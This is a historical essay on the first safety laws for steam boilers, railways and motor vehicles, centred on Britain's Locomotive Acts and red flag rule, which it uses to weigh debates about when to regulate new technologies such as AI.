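# Early laws on steam boilers, railways and motor vehicles, and what they suggest about the timing of AI rules

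## The three technologies, their first laws, and what makes a rule premature

Between the 1820s and the 1910s, governments in Europe and the United States wrote their first safety laws for high-pressure steam boilers, railways and self-moving road vehicles. They acted at very different stages in the spread of these technologies. France regulated boilers when it had about two hundred steam engines and had not yet had an accident. Britain had thousands of boilers by 1817 but did not regulate the safety of those in factories until 1902, according to the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. The first petrol cars in Britain were subject to rules that Parliament had written in the 1860s for farm engines.

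Writers on artificial intelligence cite these laws because legislators again have to decide whether to regulate a technology that is still changing, and the results of the earlier decisions are known. Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, compared early steam engines with software in dangerous devices. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that premature regulation may lock in early designs, using the printing press, the elevator and other cases as evidence. Both sides of the debate over timing can cite the boiler, railway and motor laws, since some came late and some came early.

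### Boilers, railways and road engines

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Most eighteenth-century engines used steam barely above atmospheric pressure. From about 1800, engineers built engines that used steam at several times that pressure, which gave more power from a smaller machine and saved coal. The Cornish boiler, a common type, was an iron cylinder with the fire in a tube running through it. According to an account on Electric Scotland, the Manchester engineer William Fairbairn always favoured high-pressure steam for its economy, but fear of the boilers limited its use.

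The fear was justified. Steam pressure stretches the shell of a cylindrical boiler around its circumference, and the stress in the metal equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the plate. A typical Mississippi steamboat boiler was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). At, say, 100 pounds per square inch, the stress is 100 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 8,400 pounds per square inch. Sound iron with water behind it can bear several times as much, but a corroded plate or a bad riveted joint may not. If the water level drops and the exposed iron gets red-hot, the iron loses most of its strength. When the shell tears, the pressure falls and much of the water, already far above its normal boiling point, turns to steam at once, and this expansion causes most of the damage.

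On American river boats, the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped. Crews kept the fire going to save time, and the water in the boiler ran low. Langlois and colleagues report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. Boatmen knew that low water and explosions went together but could not explain why. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler.

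An early railway company obtained its own Act of Parliament, bought a strip of land, laid iron rails and ran locomotives powered by this kind of boiler. Trains were very fast by road standards, though slow by later ones. The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1844* required a daily cheap train to average at least 12 miles an hour including stops, and allowed the Postmaster General to demand up to 27 for the mails. Trains were hard to stop because iron wheels grip iron rails poorly and guards worked the brakes by hand on only a few vehicles. Staff kept trains apart by letting some minutes pass between departures, which did not protect a train that had broken down ahead.

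Engineers found remedies over the following decades, and the UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* lists the main ones. Under the block system, signalmen admit one train at a time to each stretch of line. Interlocking mechanically links signals and points (the movable rails at a junction) so that a signalman cannot give a clear signal for a route that is not safely set. Continuous brakes act along the whole train when the driver applies them.

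Steam vehicles also ran on ordinary roads. In the 1830s a few builders operated passenger coaches, muffling the exhaust and hiding the moving parts. Those coaches had all but vanished by 1860, and the steam vehicle villagers usually met by then was the traction engine, a heavy self-propelled engine, sometimes eight feet wide, that travelled from farm to farm to pull a plough or haul wagons. Petrol cars went on sale in Germany and France around 1890. A book review in Resilience gives a rough figure of 8,000 cars on each side of the Atlantic in 1900.

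### The main laws

| Date | Place | What the law did | State of the technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1823 | France | Put high-pressure boilers under national safety standards | About 200 steam engines in the country, no accident there yet |
| 1838 | United States | Required inspection of steamboat hulls and boilers | River steamboat engine near its lasting form; causes of explosions in dispute |
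| 1838 | Prussia | Regulated railway companies and made them answer for damage without proof of carelessness (strict liability) | First Prussian steam railway opened the same autumn |
| 1840 | Britain | Required notice before a railway opened and reports of accidents; allowed state inspectors | Ten years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened |
| 1844 | Britain | Required cheap daily trains with seats and shelter; gave the state an option to buy new lines after 21 years | Railway building boom beginning |
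| 1846 | Britain | Fixed the distance between the rails (the gauge) on new passenger lines | Two rival gauges in use |
| 1852 | United States | Tightened the steamboat rules and added nine supervising inspectors | Better feed pumps and water gauges spreading |
| 1861 | Britain | Set tolls, weights and speed limits for road locomotives: 10 mph in the country, 5 in towns | Traction engines, mostly for farm work |
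| 1865 | Britain | Cut the limits to 4 and 2 mph and put a person with a red flag in front | The same machines; the petrol car still twenty years off |
| 1871 | United States | Rewrote the steamboat code and gave the inspectors a single national head | Steamboats familiar and losing traffic to railways |
| 1889 | Britain | Let the Board of Trade, a government department, order block working, interlocking and continuous brakes | All three already in use on some lines |
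| 1893 | United States | Required power brakes and automatic couplers on interstate trains | Both devices worked; many freight cars lacked them |
| 1896 | Britain | Freed vehicles under three tons from the road locomotive laws, with a 14 mph cap | Petrol cars on sale abroad, few in Britain |
| 1903 | Britain | Required car registration and driving licences; raised the cap to 20 mph | Petrol cars spreading beside steam and electric ones |
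| 1907 | Massachusetts | Set up a board to write rules for building boilers | High-pressure boilers about a century old |

### Three senses of "premature"

People who call one of these laws premature can mean different things. They may mean that the machine's design had not settled. British manufacturers argued this before parliamentary inquiries on boilers and gasworks, saying, in Fressoz's summary, that technology was moving so fast that any prescribed solution would soon be obsolete. They also had an obvious interest in keeping inspectors out of their factories. The complaint is stronger for road vehicles, because Parliament set crew and speed rules for traction engines, and the same law applied to petrol cars when they arrived.

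People who call a rule premature may also mean that nobody yet knew what harm the machine would do. In an exchange in Hansard (1908), the record of debates in Parliament, members wanted to keep fast cars off the road because they raised dust and broke up the surface. The members did not mention smog, and they could not have mentioned lead, because refiners had not yet added it to petrol. The UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903* had made reckless driving an offence, which was a danger anyone on the road could see, but it could hardly have provided for the exhaust of millions of cars.

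A rule is premature in the remaining sense when the regulator knows too little to write a good one or to enforce it. Fressoz notes that the French academicians who set the standards for safety valves had no practical experience of handling them, and the fellows of the Royal Society whom Parliament consulted admitted a similar weakness.

The American steamboat law of 1838 shows why it is useful to distinguish these. The harm was well known by then. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened within a decade of Robert Fulton's first commercial boat of 1807, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The design was also largely settled. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, judged that the river engine had reached "its fully developed form" by the end of the 1830s.

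The 1838 law was late, coming after twenty years of explosions, but it was also premature in the sense that Congress lacked expertise. Between 1831 and 1836, a federally funded team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had blown up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and the argument about causes continued through the 1840s. The statute required boiler inspections every six months, according to a court's summary in Federal Cases, and left the choice of inspectors to the local federal judge, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

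British lawmakers began with the same ignorance about railways but handled it differently. The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required companies to give a month's notice before opening a line and to report accidents that injured people when the Board of Trade asked for returns. It also let the Board send inspectors, none of whom could have held office in a railway company within the previous year. It prescribed no design for track or engines. Two years later, the UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act, 1842* let the Board postpone an opening that its inspector thought dangerous. A regulator that knows little about a technology can still require companies to report on it, and a reporting duty goes out of date more slowly than a numerical requirement.

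### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the usual version of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these conditions seldom hold together. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The cost rises because other things are built around the technology, and changing it means changing them too.

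Collingridge's own example was the car. In Croy's retelling in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), a government in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or leaded petrol. A government today can see the damage but struggles to change anything.

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem, the complaint that technology changes faster than law. But the two differ, because passing laws faster would solve the pacing problem without showing lawmakers what harms to expect. A parliament that could pass a statute overnight in 1908 would still have known nothing about leaded petrol.

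Boilers come close to a natural test of the dilemma because two countries faced the same machine at different stages of its adoption. Fressoz argues that when the question reached the British Parliament in 1817, a standard for existing boilers would have been impractical, and one that exempted them would have been unfair to newcomers. France could act more easily because it had so few engines. It also had some evidence of the danger, which Collingridge's reasoning would not predict at such an early stage, because its interior minister had heard about explosions in England and the United States. Unlike the first adopter, a country that adopts a technology late can learn from other countries' accidents while it still has few machines of its own.

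The French case fits Croy's main objection, that knowledge comes in degrees. It was much easier to forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908, and our knowledge of most technologies falls somewhere between total ignorance and hindsight.

Collingridge thought control was possible. He gave up on prediction and recommended decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument, which includes advice to keep several technical options open. Croy doubts that the remedy works, because flexibility costs money and someone who cannot predict harms cannot tell how much flexibility is worth buying. This objection seems right about machines but weaker against statutes, since a clause that lets a board change a number costs little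 to write. Uncertainty about next year's number does cost manufacturers something, however.

### Design rules, performance rules, delegated power and lock-in

A design rule prescribes how to build a thing. For example, a French circular of 1828 set a boiler's minimum thickness using a formula based on its diameter and working pressure. A performance rule prescribes a result and leaves the means open. The UK's Act of 1889 required train brakes to act instantly, work on every vehicle and apply themselves if the connection along the train failed. A company could meet those conditions with compressed air or a vacuum. The boundary is blurry, because the same section of the Act allowed the Board of Trade to impose the block system, a particular method of keeping trains apart.

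Delegated power is authority that a statute gives to a minister, agency or board to set or change detailed rules without a new statute. The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* capped the speed of light vehicles at fourteen miles an hour and let the Local Government Board, a government department, set any lower limit, but not a higher one. Parliament had to pass a new Act in 1903 to raise the cap to twenty. That Act had an expiry clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The date was 31 December 1906, according to *Motor Car Act 1903*, an online encyclopedia entry.

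Lock-in is the persistence of a rule or standard after its original reason has gone, because changing it is costly or nobody has the power to. The usual railway gauge, four feet eight and a half inches, came from horse-drawn coal wagonways in the north-east of England. The Great Western Railway chose about seven feet instead, for speed and stability. The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846* made the narrower gauge compulsory for new passenger lines in Great Britain, unless a special Act said otherwise. It also banned companies from altering the gauge of any passenger line, with a penalty of ten pounds per mile per day. Parliament had a sensible reason, since goods had to be moved between wagons wherever the two gauges met. But most of the country's track already had the narrower gauge, and the Act added a legal barrier to the cost of moving the rails.

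## How British law classed every self-moving road vehicle as a traction engine, 1861–1896

The gauge Act of 1846 fixed a choice between two systems that Parliament had examined, but the road locomotive Acts of the 1860s set rules for every self-moving road vehicle when Parliament had looked closely at only one kind, the traction engine. The debates show that the strictest of these, the Act of 1865, came from supporters of the farm engine, though popular histories often treat the Acts as an attack on the motor car. These supporters accepted fixed rules because the flexible ones were keeping their machines off the roads in daylight.

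| Act | Speed limit in country and town | Crew | Person walking ahead | Who could add restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1861 | 10 and 5 mph | Two, more for a train of waggons | None | Home Secretary, by order |
| 1865 | 4 and 2 mph | Three, more for a train of waggons | At least 60 yards in front, with a red flag | Town authorities |
| 1878 | 4 and 2 mph | As in 1865 | At least 20 yards in front, no flag | Counties and larger towns, by byelaw |
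| 1896 (vehicles under three tons) | 14 mph | No special rule | None | Local Government Board |

### The 1861 Act and the night orders

The UK Parliament's *Locomotive Act 1861* opens by describing two problems with older law. Some local turnpike Acts (a turnpike was a toll road run by trustees) allowed tolls high enough to keep locomotives off the road, and Parliament had written the clauses on weighing waggons before anyone expected engines to pull them. Engine owners had reason to welcome most of the new Act, which replaced these rules with a national scale of maximum tolls, limits on size and weight, and the speed limits of ten and five miles an hour.

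Their trouble came from section 5 of the *Locomotive Act 1861*, which let the Home Secretary ban any kind of locomotive from every highway in the country, ban all locomotives from a particular district, or otherwise "restrict" their use. An order took effect when published in the London Gazette, and the Home Secretary could revoke or alter it at any time. This delegated power was very broad, but a minister who could tighten the rules for one type of engine had no authority to loosen them for another.

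The orders began in 1862. Hansard records that Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, explained the procedure to the Commons in April 1865. Residents complained, local magistrates backed them, and the Home Office asked the county's chief constable to check the facts. Grey had never banned engines outright, but in several places he had confined them to the night, generally from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning. John Agnew, who traced the orders through the Gazette and local newspapers, quotes Grey telling a delegation that he felt bound to act once a chief constable had confirmed a complaint. If so, he had less discretion in practice than the statute gave him. Agnew also found that a minority of residents had obtained the order at Eastry in Kent, and that the Leeds Mercury had published doubts about whether another chief constable, who strongly opposed steam engines, had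 ever seen one.

A night order barred farmers from moving a ploughing engine by road in daytime, even between neighbouring fields. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the Lords that he would have to give the engines up if he could move them only between midnight and six, because getting them into a field in the dark was so difficult. The Earl of Hardwicke said in the same debate, reported in Hansard, that appeals to the Home Secretary had "almost entirely put a stop to" a valuable form of haulage. Hardwicke was promoting a Bill and may have exaggerated, but Grey, who had signed the orders, also thought the owners had a reasonable complaint.

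Grey had reasons for the orders too. He said the engines were "formidable affairs in narrow lanes" and that there had been fatal accidents. The usual danger was that a horse would bolt in fright. Other members thought the carters were more to blame than the engines. The Earl of Caithness had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without, by his own account, frightening a single horse. He said the carters alarmed the horses themselves, by seizing and shaking the animal's head when they saw him coming.

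### The bargain of 1865

Three MPs, Holland, Dering and Hay, introduced a Bill in March 1865. Hansard records its purpose as regulating locomotives on roads "for agricultural and other purposes". A month earlier, a deputation that included the engine builder Thomas Aveling had complained to the Home Secretary about the orders.

The Bill abolished the Home Secretary's power and in exchange set precautions for every engine on every road. Each engine had to have three attendants, one of them walking in front. The driver could not sound the whistle or blow off steam on the road, and had to stop whenever someone with a horse signalled. The speed limits fell to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns.

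Other clauses eased restrictions on the owners. Under the 1861 Act an engine wider than seven feet or heavier than twelve tons needed special permission, and the Bill raised these limits to nine feet and fourteen tons. It also let farmers run ploughing engines within twenty-five yards of a road, which the existing law allowed only behind a screen. One MP said that without this change the edge of every field beside a road would go unploughed.

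The lower speed limits probably did little harm to the farm trade. An engine following a man on foot cannot go much faster than he walks, and four miles an hour is a brisk walk. The limit of two miles an hour was harder to defend. Ayrton, a London MP, almost believed that ten miles an hour would be better in the capital, because a slow engine blocks the street for longer.

In most of the hostile speeches, speakers complained that the Bill was too lenient towards engines. Greenwood warned the Commons committee about what road repairs would cost smaller ratepayers. According to Hansard, he moved to reject the Bill at its third reading on 15 May because it would let locomotives onto roads too narrow and too weak for them. In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon and Viscount Melville objected to taking away the minister's power.

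The committee argued longest about how far ahead of the engine the man should walk. The draft said "not less than" sixty yards. Fellowes wanted a hundred. Sir John Shelley replied that at a hundred yards the man might as well be in the next parish, and proposed "not more than" sixty. Sir William Miles had already pointed out that a driver would often not see a man so far ahead. Dering, one of the sponsors, doubted that the committee could settle any exact distance, since a straight country road and a winding lane called for different ones. Members voted 90 to 32 against keeping the word "less", so it became "more". They then voted 73 to 35 to keep the figure at sixty. Henley joked that the attendants would need a string round the wrist to keep them from straying beyond the legal distance and being informed on.

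When the Bill reached the Lords, Carnarvon found an obvious flaw in the amended clause. A man required to walk not more than sixty yards ahead could walk five yards ahead, where he would be no use. The Lords sent the Bill to a select committee and named its members, including Carnarvon and Hardwicke, on 12 June.

The Act became law on 5 July 1865. By then it required the man to walk at least sixty yards ahead and carry a red flag, constantly displayed. Nobody had mentioned a flag in the Commons committee or in the Lords' debate, where Carnarvon spoke of the man signalling with his hand. Both changes must therefore have come after the Lords' debate, most likely in the select committee. A flag would also have met the objection about distance, since a driver can see one where he might miss a raised hand.

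The Commons committee also gave Grey a saving clause that kept the right to sue for damage. His request for towns to have some control over the engines undermined the owners' compromise. They had accepted a walker and a lower speed limit to escape the night orders, but Agnew found that new local orders were in force before the end of the year in Bury St Edmunds, Cambridge, Dover, London and Stoke-upon-Trent, so owners there faced all three restrictions. One order let engines move only between three and eight in the morning.

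### How Parliament dropped the flag

Parliament had made the 1865 Act temporary. In 1867 a member asked whether the government would renew it along with four other expiring Acts, on subjects as varied as extradition and dockyards. According to Hansard, the Chancellor replied that a general Expiring Laws Bill would cover them. Acts renewed together in this way get little scrutiny. In 1871 Earl Grey hoped the Lords would refuse to renew the Act unless a reform Bill passed that session. No reform passed, and the Act stayed in force.

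That Bill, from the Earl of Dunmore, would have abolished the flag, cut the crew to two and doubled the speed limits to eight and four miles an hour. Dunmore told the Lords that the flag was "a positive nuisance" because it frightened horses that might otherwise have passed the engine quietly (Hansard). The speed limit made things worse in a way nobody had raised in 1865. An engine held to a crawl produced more steam than it used, and letting out the excess was noisy. The limit therefore pushed drivers to blow off steam on the road, which the Act forbade.

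A Commons committee took evidence in 1873, and Colonel Chaplin brought in another Bill in 1877. He told the House that the flag was useless and that witnesses had told the committee it scared horses. An opponent answered that twelve of the fifteen witnesses had an interest in making or promoting the engines. This is a fair reason to discount the evidence, though Chaplin had a partial answer, since even hostile witnesses had admitted that horses soon got used to engines.

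Chaplin proposed replacing the flag with a red hatband bearing the word "Locomotive" in white letters. One speaker called this mere playing. Several members thought that only the government had the information to legislate on the subject, and Chaplin withdrew the Bill. In the same debate, recorded in Hansard, a supporter of the Bill hoped that light passenger locomotives would soon run on the roads at nine or ten miles an hour.

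The government brought in its own measure in 1878. Sclater-Booth, the President of the Local Government Board, said everyone agreed on getting rid of the flag, which did more harm than good. Colonel Beaumont wanted to abolish the man who carried it as well, describing his duty as "to frighten the horses first and render assistance afterwards". The Bill at that stage kept the man but put him beside the engine. Beresford Hope replied that the flag was a distraction from the real question of whether the man went ahead or stayed alongside. He argued that in a crooked lane, a man beside the engine would arrive too late to stop a horse from plunging. Hansard records a vote of 185 to 76 to keep the clause, but the Act as passed moved towards Hope's position and required the man to walk at least twenty yards in front.

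The flag rule ended in England and Wales in 1878, seven years before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. Parliament passed a separate amending Act for Scotland the same year. The speed limits and the requirement for a three-person crew remained in force.

Some councils still required a flag after 1878, according to Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023), but didn't specify its size. Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, sent his young son ahead of his car with an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil, which infuriated the police. These local rules may be one reason so many later accounts date the end of the national rule to 1896.

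The 1878 Act also relaxed the 1861 rule that engines must consume their own smoke, requiring only that they be built on a principle that would let them do so. Clare Read, a farmers' MP, said that no locomotive yet invented could consume its own smoke, and Sclater-Booth agreed that the rule had led to unjust prosecutions. The original rule was a performance rule, and it failed because no available design could meet it.

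In the same debate, Sir Baldwyn Leighton raised the more general worry that fixed limits on weight and wheel width would "put a bar in the way of improvements", and he wanted local authorities to be able to waive them. Sclater-Booth rejected this because an engine subject to different rules in every county, or even every parish, would be in an intolerable position. He had a point, since the engine trade had wanted uniform rules in 1861 and again in 1865, but uniformity left nobody with the power to make an exception.

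### "Steam or any other than animal power"

None of these debates settled what a locomotive was. The toll clause of the *Locomotive Act 1861* refers to a locomotive "propelled by any Power". The rules of 1865, which Agnew quotes, applied to every locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power". It was natural to separate animal power from all other power in the 1860s, when horses pulled nearly everything on the roads and the rest was mostly heavy steam engines travelling to fields.

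The Acts required special permission for engines over fourteen tons but set no minimum weight, so they covered even the lightest machines. A clause exempting anything under, say, one ton would not have affected the farm engines, but nobody in the 1865 debates seems to have proposed one.

The 1865 Act was hardly premature for traction engines. Their general form was familiar, people had seen the harm they did, and the Home Office had dealt with complaints for more than three years. But the Act's definition also covered designs that did not yet exist, and regulating those was premature because Parliament had no idea what harm they would do.

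The mistake was partly understandable, because the petrol car was still twenty years away in 1865. But light passenger steam carriages had already been in use and disappeared. Agnew notes that in one month of 1836, a steam carriage built by Walter Hancock carried 2,980 passengers on 158 trips between the City of London and its suburbs. In 1871 Dunmore told the Lords about a successful trial of steam omnibuses in Paris, and in 1877 a member spoke openly of looking forward to light passenger engines. The mistake is much harder to excuse in the Act of 1878, which amended nearly every other part of the law but kept the definition.

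The problem reached the courts three years later. Sir Thomas Parkyns and Arthur Bateman had designed a pedal tricycle with a small steam engine attached, which they showed at the Stanley Cycle Show of 1881. Grace's Guide's *Thomas Parkyns* gives its weight as 220 pounds, about 1/140 of the fourteen tons that Parliament had in mind. Magistrates fined Parkyns a shilling for riding it at more than walking pace. He appealed, arguing that light tricycles had not existed when Parliament passed the law. The appeal failed, according to Motorcycle Timeline.

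Judges of the period were used to applying old words to new machines. In *Taylor v Goodwin* (1879), two judges held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under an Act of 1835, so its rider could be guilty of furious driving. Mr Justice Bigham reasoned in the same way in *Cannan v Earl of Abingdon* (1900), a case about a bridge toll, saying that the framers of the Act had no doubt never imagined a bicycle but that their language covered it.

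The bicycle ruling of 1879 also suited the purpose of the old law, because a cyclist riding furiously endangers people much as a carriage does. The steam tricycle fits its statute less well, because it could not block a nine-foot lane or break a bridge, although its small engine might still have startled a horse.

The argument that had failed for Parkyns returned with the petrol car. In October 1895 a police superintendent in Farnham stopped John Henry Knight's small car and asked whether it was a steam engine. Knight said it was not, but the magistrates fined him and his driver half a crown each for using a locomotive without a licence. The next year, Walter Arnold appeared in court at Tunbridge Wells on charges that included exceeding two miles an hour. His lawyer again argued that such vehicles had not existed in 1865, according to the IET's *The not quite so fast and the furious*.

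### A minister without powers, and the new class of 1896

Under the 1861 Act, the Home Secretary was the natural person to ask for a change in the rules, but from 1865 there was nobody in government to ask. In July 1883 a traction engine in Derbyshire frightened an excursion party's horses, and Lord Edward Cavendish asked Sir Charles Dilke, President of the Local Government Board, to issue new safety regulations. Dilke replied, according to Hansard, that the Acts gave his Board no authority to make any. He could only recite the statutory rules, which by then required someone to walk twenty yards ahead of the engine but no longer required a flag, and point to the byelaws that Derbyshire had made and his Board had confirmed.

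Cavendish wanted stricter rules, but a maker of light vehicles who wanted looser ones would have got the same answer. Keeping the 1861 power would not have been enough to solve this, since it only allowed a minister to restrict. But under the 1861 rules a light car would have had limits of ten and five miles an hour, with a crew of two and nobody walking in front, which was much better than what it got. The engine owners of 1865 had made a reasonable trade for themselves, but part of the burden fell on the makers of other vehicles, who were not there to object.

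A Bill of June 1895 would have separated the two kinds of vehicle by use, exempting carriages not "used for traction purposes" (hauling other things). According to Hansard, its mover told the Commons that visitors to Paris could see carriages driven by petroleum, steam and electricity, and that one had just won a trial run between Paris and Bordeaux at fifteen miles an hour. He said British law practically prohibited such vehicles, although Parliament had aimed it mainly at traction engines. The government fell soon afterwards and the Bill lapsed.

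The Act of 1896 exempted vehicles weighing under three tons unladen from the earlier locomotive Acts. It called them "light locomotives" and treated them in most respects as carriages. According to Commercial Motor's *The Law of Heavy Motorcars I*, a light locomotive could pull only one other vehicle, the two together could not weigh more than four tons unladen, and it could not give off smoke or visible vapour except by accident. The Act also required it to carry a bell or other warning instrument, whereas a traction engine's driver could not use his whistle at all. A Secretary of State could make rules for storing the light locomotive's petrol.

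A three-ton limit is easier to apply than a test of what a vehicle is for, because a weighbridge can settle disputes about weight. But a motor lorry slightly over the limit was still a traction engine in law.

The 1865 Act's speed limits still applied to heavy engines after 1896. In 1903 a civilian driver at Aldershot was charged with driving a steam locomotive at more than three miles an hour where the limit was two. According to vLex's *Cooper v Hawkins*, he was not liable because the engine belonged to the Crown and the Act did not mention the Crown. As late as 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives Article IL* advised employers to give their drivers a list of the regulations, starting with the limits of four and two miles an hour. Those limits were still law half a century after Parliament chose them, although critics had told the Lords in 1871 and the Commons in 1877 what was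 wrong with them.

### Did railway and coach companies lobby for the 1865 Act?

Marsden writes in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* that the Act followed "intense lobbying from horse-drawn carriage operators and the public railway ...", which is a common version of the story. The motive is plausible, since both businesses stood to lose passengers and freight to steam vehicles on the roads.

The debates of 1865 give little support to this claim. The lobbying that Agnew documents came from engine builders and farmers who wanted the night orders removed. The members who attacked the Bill talked about horses, narrow lanes and the cost of repairing roads, and none spoke up for railway or coach companies. If those companies had wanted to cripple steam vehicles on the roads, they would have done better to leave the 1861 Act alone, because the Home Secretary's orders were already doing it. There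 may still have been private pressure, particularly in the Lords select committee, where the flag requirement was probably added. But the usual retellings offer no evidence of intense lobbying, such as a petition or a letter.

There is better evidence for the 1830s. In 1833 a court convicted the driver of a horse-drawn Paddington omnibus of deliberately damaging Hancock's steam carriage. A speaker in the 1877 debate recalled a passenger engine that ran out of Glasgow in 1834 or 1835. In that account, the road's trustees raised the tolls, then covered the road with broken stone, which shattered the wheels daily, and the boiler eventually burst under the strain and killed the passengers. The later story about the red flag may well be a memory of these fights, placed in the wrong decade.

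## Did the red flag law hold back the British car industry?

Some innovation in powered road transport continued in Britain after the Act of 1865, which people now mostly cite as proof that early regulation can cripple an industry. Marsden quotes the overstated claim that the Act "effectively stopped innovation" in the field for over a quarter of a century. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Motor Vehicles* (1911) calls the Act a "crushing blow", but it also lists five British builders of light steam vehicles between 1866 and 1878, three makers of electric carriages in the 1880s, and a petrol tricycle that a man named Butler built in 1885.

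The Act could not have harmed the petrol car before engines were light enough to build one. According to Foreman-Peck's *An American and European Technological Difference* (2019), oil and gas engines weighed about 300 pounds per horsepower until Gottlieb Daimler got the figure down to 90 in 1885, and the French firm De Dion-Bouton reached about 25 in 1895. Parliament freed light vehicles from the Act in November 1896, so any loss to the British petrol car dates from the eleven years before then, and probably mostly from the last few.

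### The case that it did

A car legally limited to four miles an hour is useless to anyone who needs it for work. By 1893 Émile Levassor, of the Paris firm Panhard & Levassor, had sold cars to six doctors, five travelling salesmen and three insurance agents, according to Foreman-Peck, but a British doctor had no reason to buy one. The penalties were fairly light. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* puts the total for Arnold's four convictions in 1896 at £4 6s, mostly in court costs. But few customers will pay for a machine that any village constable can stop.

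French makers also learned by racing on public roads. In the Paris–Rouen trial of 1894, 17 of the 21 qualifying vehicles finished. The average speed of finishers in the big French races rose from about 12 miles an hour in 1895 to 31 in 1900, and every maker in Europe could see from the results which designs held up. Britain's new limit of 14 miles an hour still ruled out such racing after 1896, since even the slowest finisher in the French race of July 1897 averaged 16.5. French officials disliked racing too, but when the prefect of Paris tried to prevent the Paris–Amsterdam race, the organisers started it earlier. The Locomotive Acts were not the only obstacle to racing in Britain, because the authorities there also had no power to close roads for it.

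The dates of the first companies fit this account. The promoter Harry Lawson registered Britain's first car-manufacturing group, the British Motor Syndicate, only in November 1895, and set up its Daimler subsidiary two months later. At least one British inventor, J. D. Roots, had already got round the law by selling every petrol tricycle he made to France, according to Motorcycle Timeline, a hobbyist site. Foreman-Peck concludes that safety legislation and then patents held back the early British industry, and that French imports took much of the home market as a result.

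### Other reasons for a slow start

Historians disagree about whether the law held the industry back. Foreman-Peck cites Noble and Mackenzie Junner, whose history blamed the law, and S. B. Saul, who did not think it was to blame. Noble and Mackenzie Junner's book is not a neutral source, because the industry's own trade association published it in 1946.

Economic historians who think the Act was unimportant offer other explanations. Britain had cheap coal and very good steam engines, so its engineers had less reason to work on oil and gas engines. Its large engineering firms mostly stayed out of early car making. The early carmakers cared more about traditional engineering and technical quality than about production methods or the market.

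The argument about coal is plausible for the 1880s but weaker after 1896, because by then a British maker could buy a French engine. De Dion-Bouton sold its engines on their own, including to buyers abroad, and half of the ninety exhibitors at the 1898 Paris exhibition used them.

The law may partly explain the absence of large firms. A big company has little reason to invest in vehicles that its customers can't legally drive at a useful speed.

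The argument about craft methods has some support. Thoms and Donelly, in *The Coventry motor car industry parameters and significance*, found that routine assembly work had not displaced specialised craftsmen in the city's motor works by 1914. But they also report that the bicycle firm Rudge Whitworth made 75,000 machines in 1906 with 2,700 employees. British firms were evidently willing to make light vehicles in volume when the market was large.

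Patents also make it hard to blame the Locomotive Acts for low British output in the first five years after Parliament relaxed them. Other makers faced a possible surcharge under Lawson's patent until 1901, and Herbert Austin, then working at Wolseley, abandoned an early car design because of the patent.

Starting late also had an advantage. The Encyclopedia Britannica argued in 1911 that British makers had let the French pay for the experiments and so avoided many mistakes. British engineers caught up quickly at the top of the market. In 1902 a Napier won the Gordon Bennett Cup, a race for cars built entirely in the country they represented. French cars had won it in the previous two years.

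### Britain against France, Germany and the United States

In 1895 all four countries had very few cars. The United States had four, according to FRED's *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*. No single series covers all four countries after that, so the table below mixes cars built with cars registered or in use. The French totals come from tax records in Encyclopedia Britannica, the British registrations from Grace's Guide's *1904-7 Automobile Statistics*, and the 1913 output figures from Grace's Guide's *1913 Automotive Facts and Figures*.

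| Country | 1900 | 1907 | 1913 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | – | 11,700 built; 61,617 registered | 34,000 built |
| France | About 2,400 built by three leading firms; 2,897 in use | 31,286 in use | 45,000 built |
| Germany | 600 built by Benz; 24 private vehicles registered in Berlin | – | 23,000 built |
| United States | 4,192 built; 8,000 registered | 140,300 registered | About 400,000 built |

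British buyers caught up faster than British makers. Registration figures overstate British car ownership because they include cars that had fallen out of use, but tax records also show Britain ahead of France. In 1908, twelve years after the law changed, the British government issued licences for 48,019 private cars, about twice the 22,252 pleasure cars that France taxed.

Many of those cars were foreign. In 1907 Britain imported 4,300 complete cars, according to Grace's Guide's *1907 Automotive Facts and Figures*, or more than one for every three it built. British output grew quickly, from about 4,000 vehicles in 1905 to 11,700 in 1907. By 1913 Britain built about three-quarters as many vehicles as France and one and a half times as many as Germany, and it exported slightly more than it imported (7,500 against 6,600). But the largest producer in Britain that year was Ford, an American company,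 which assembled 6,139 cars from kits shipped across the Atlantic. Wolseley came second with 3,000.

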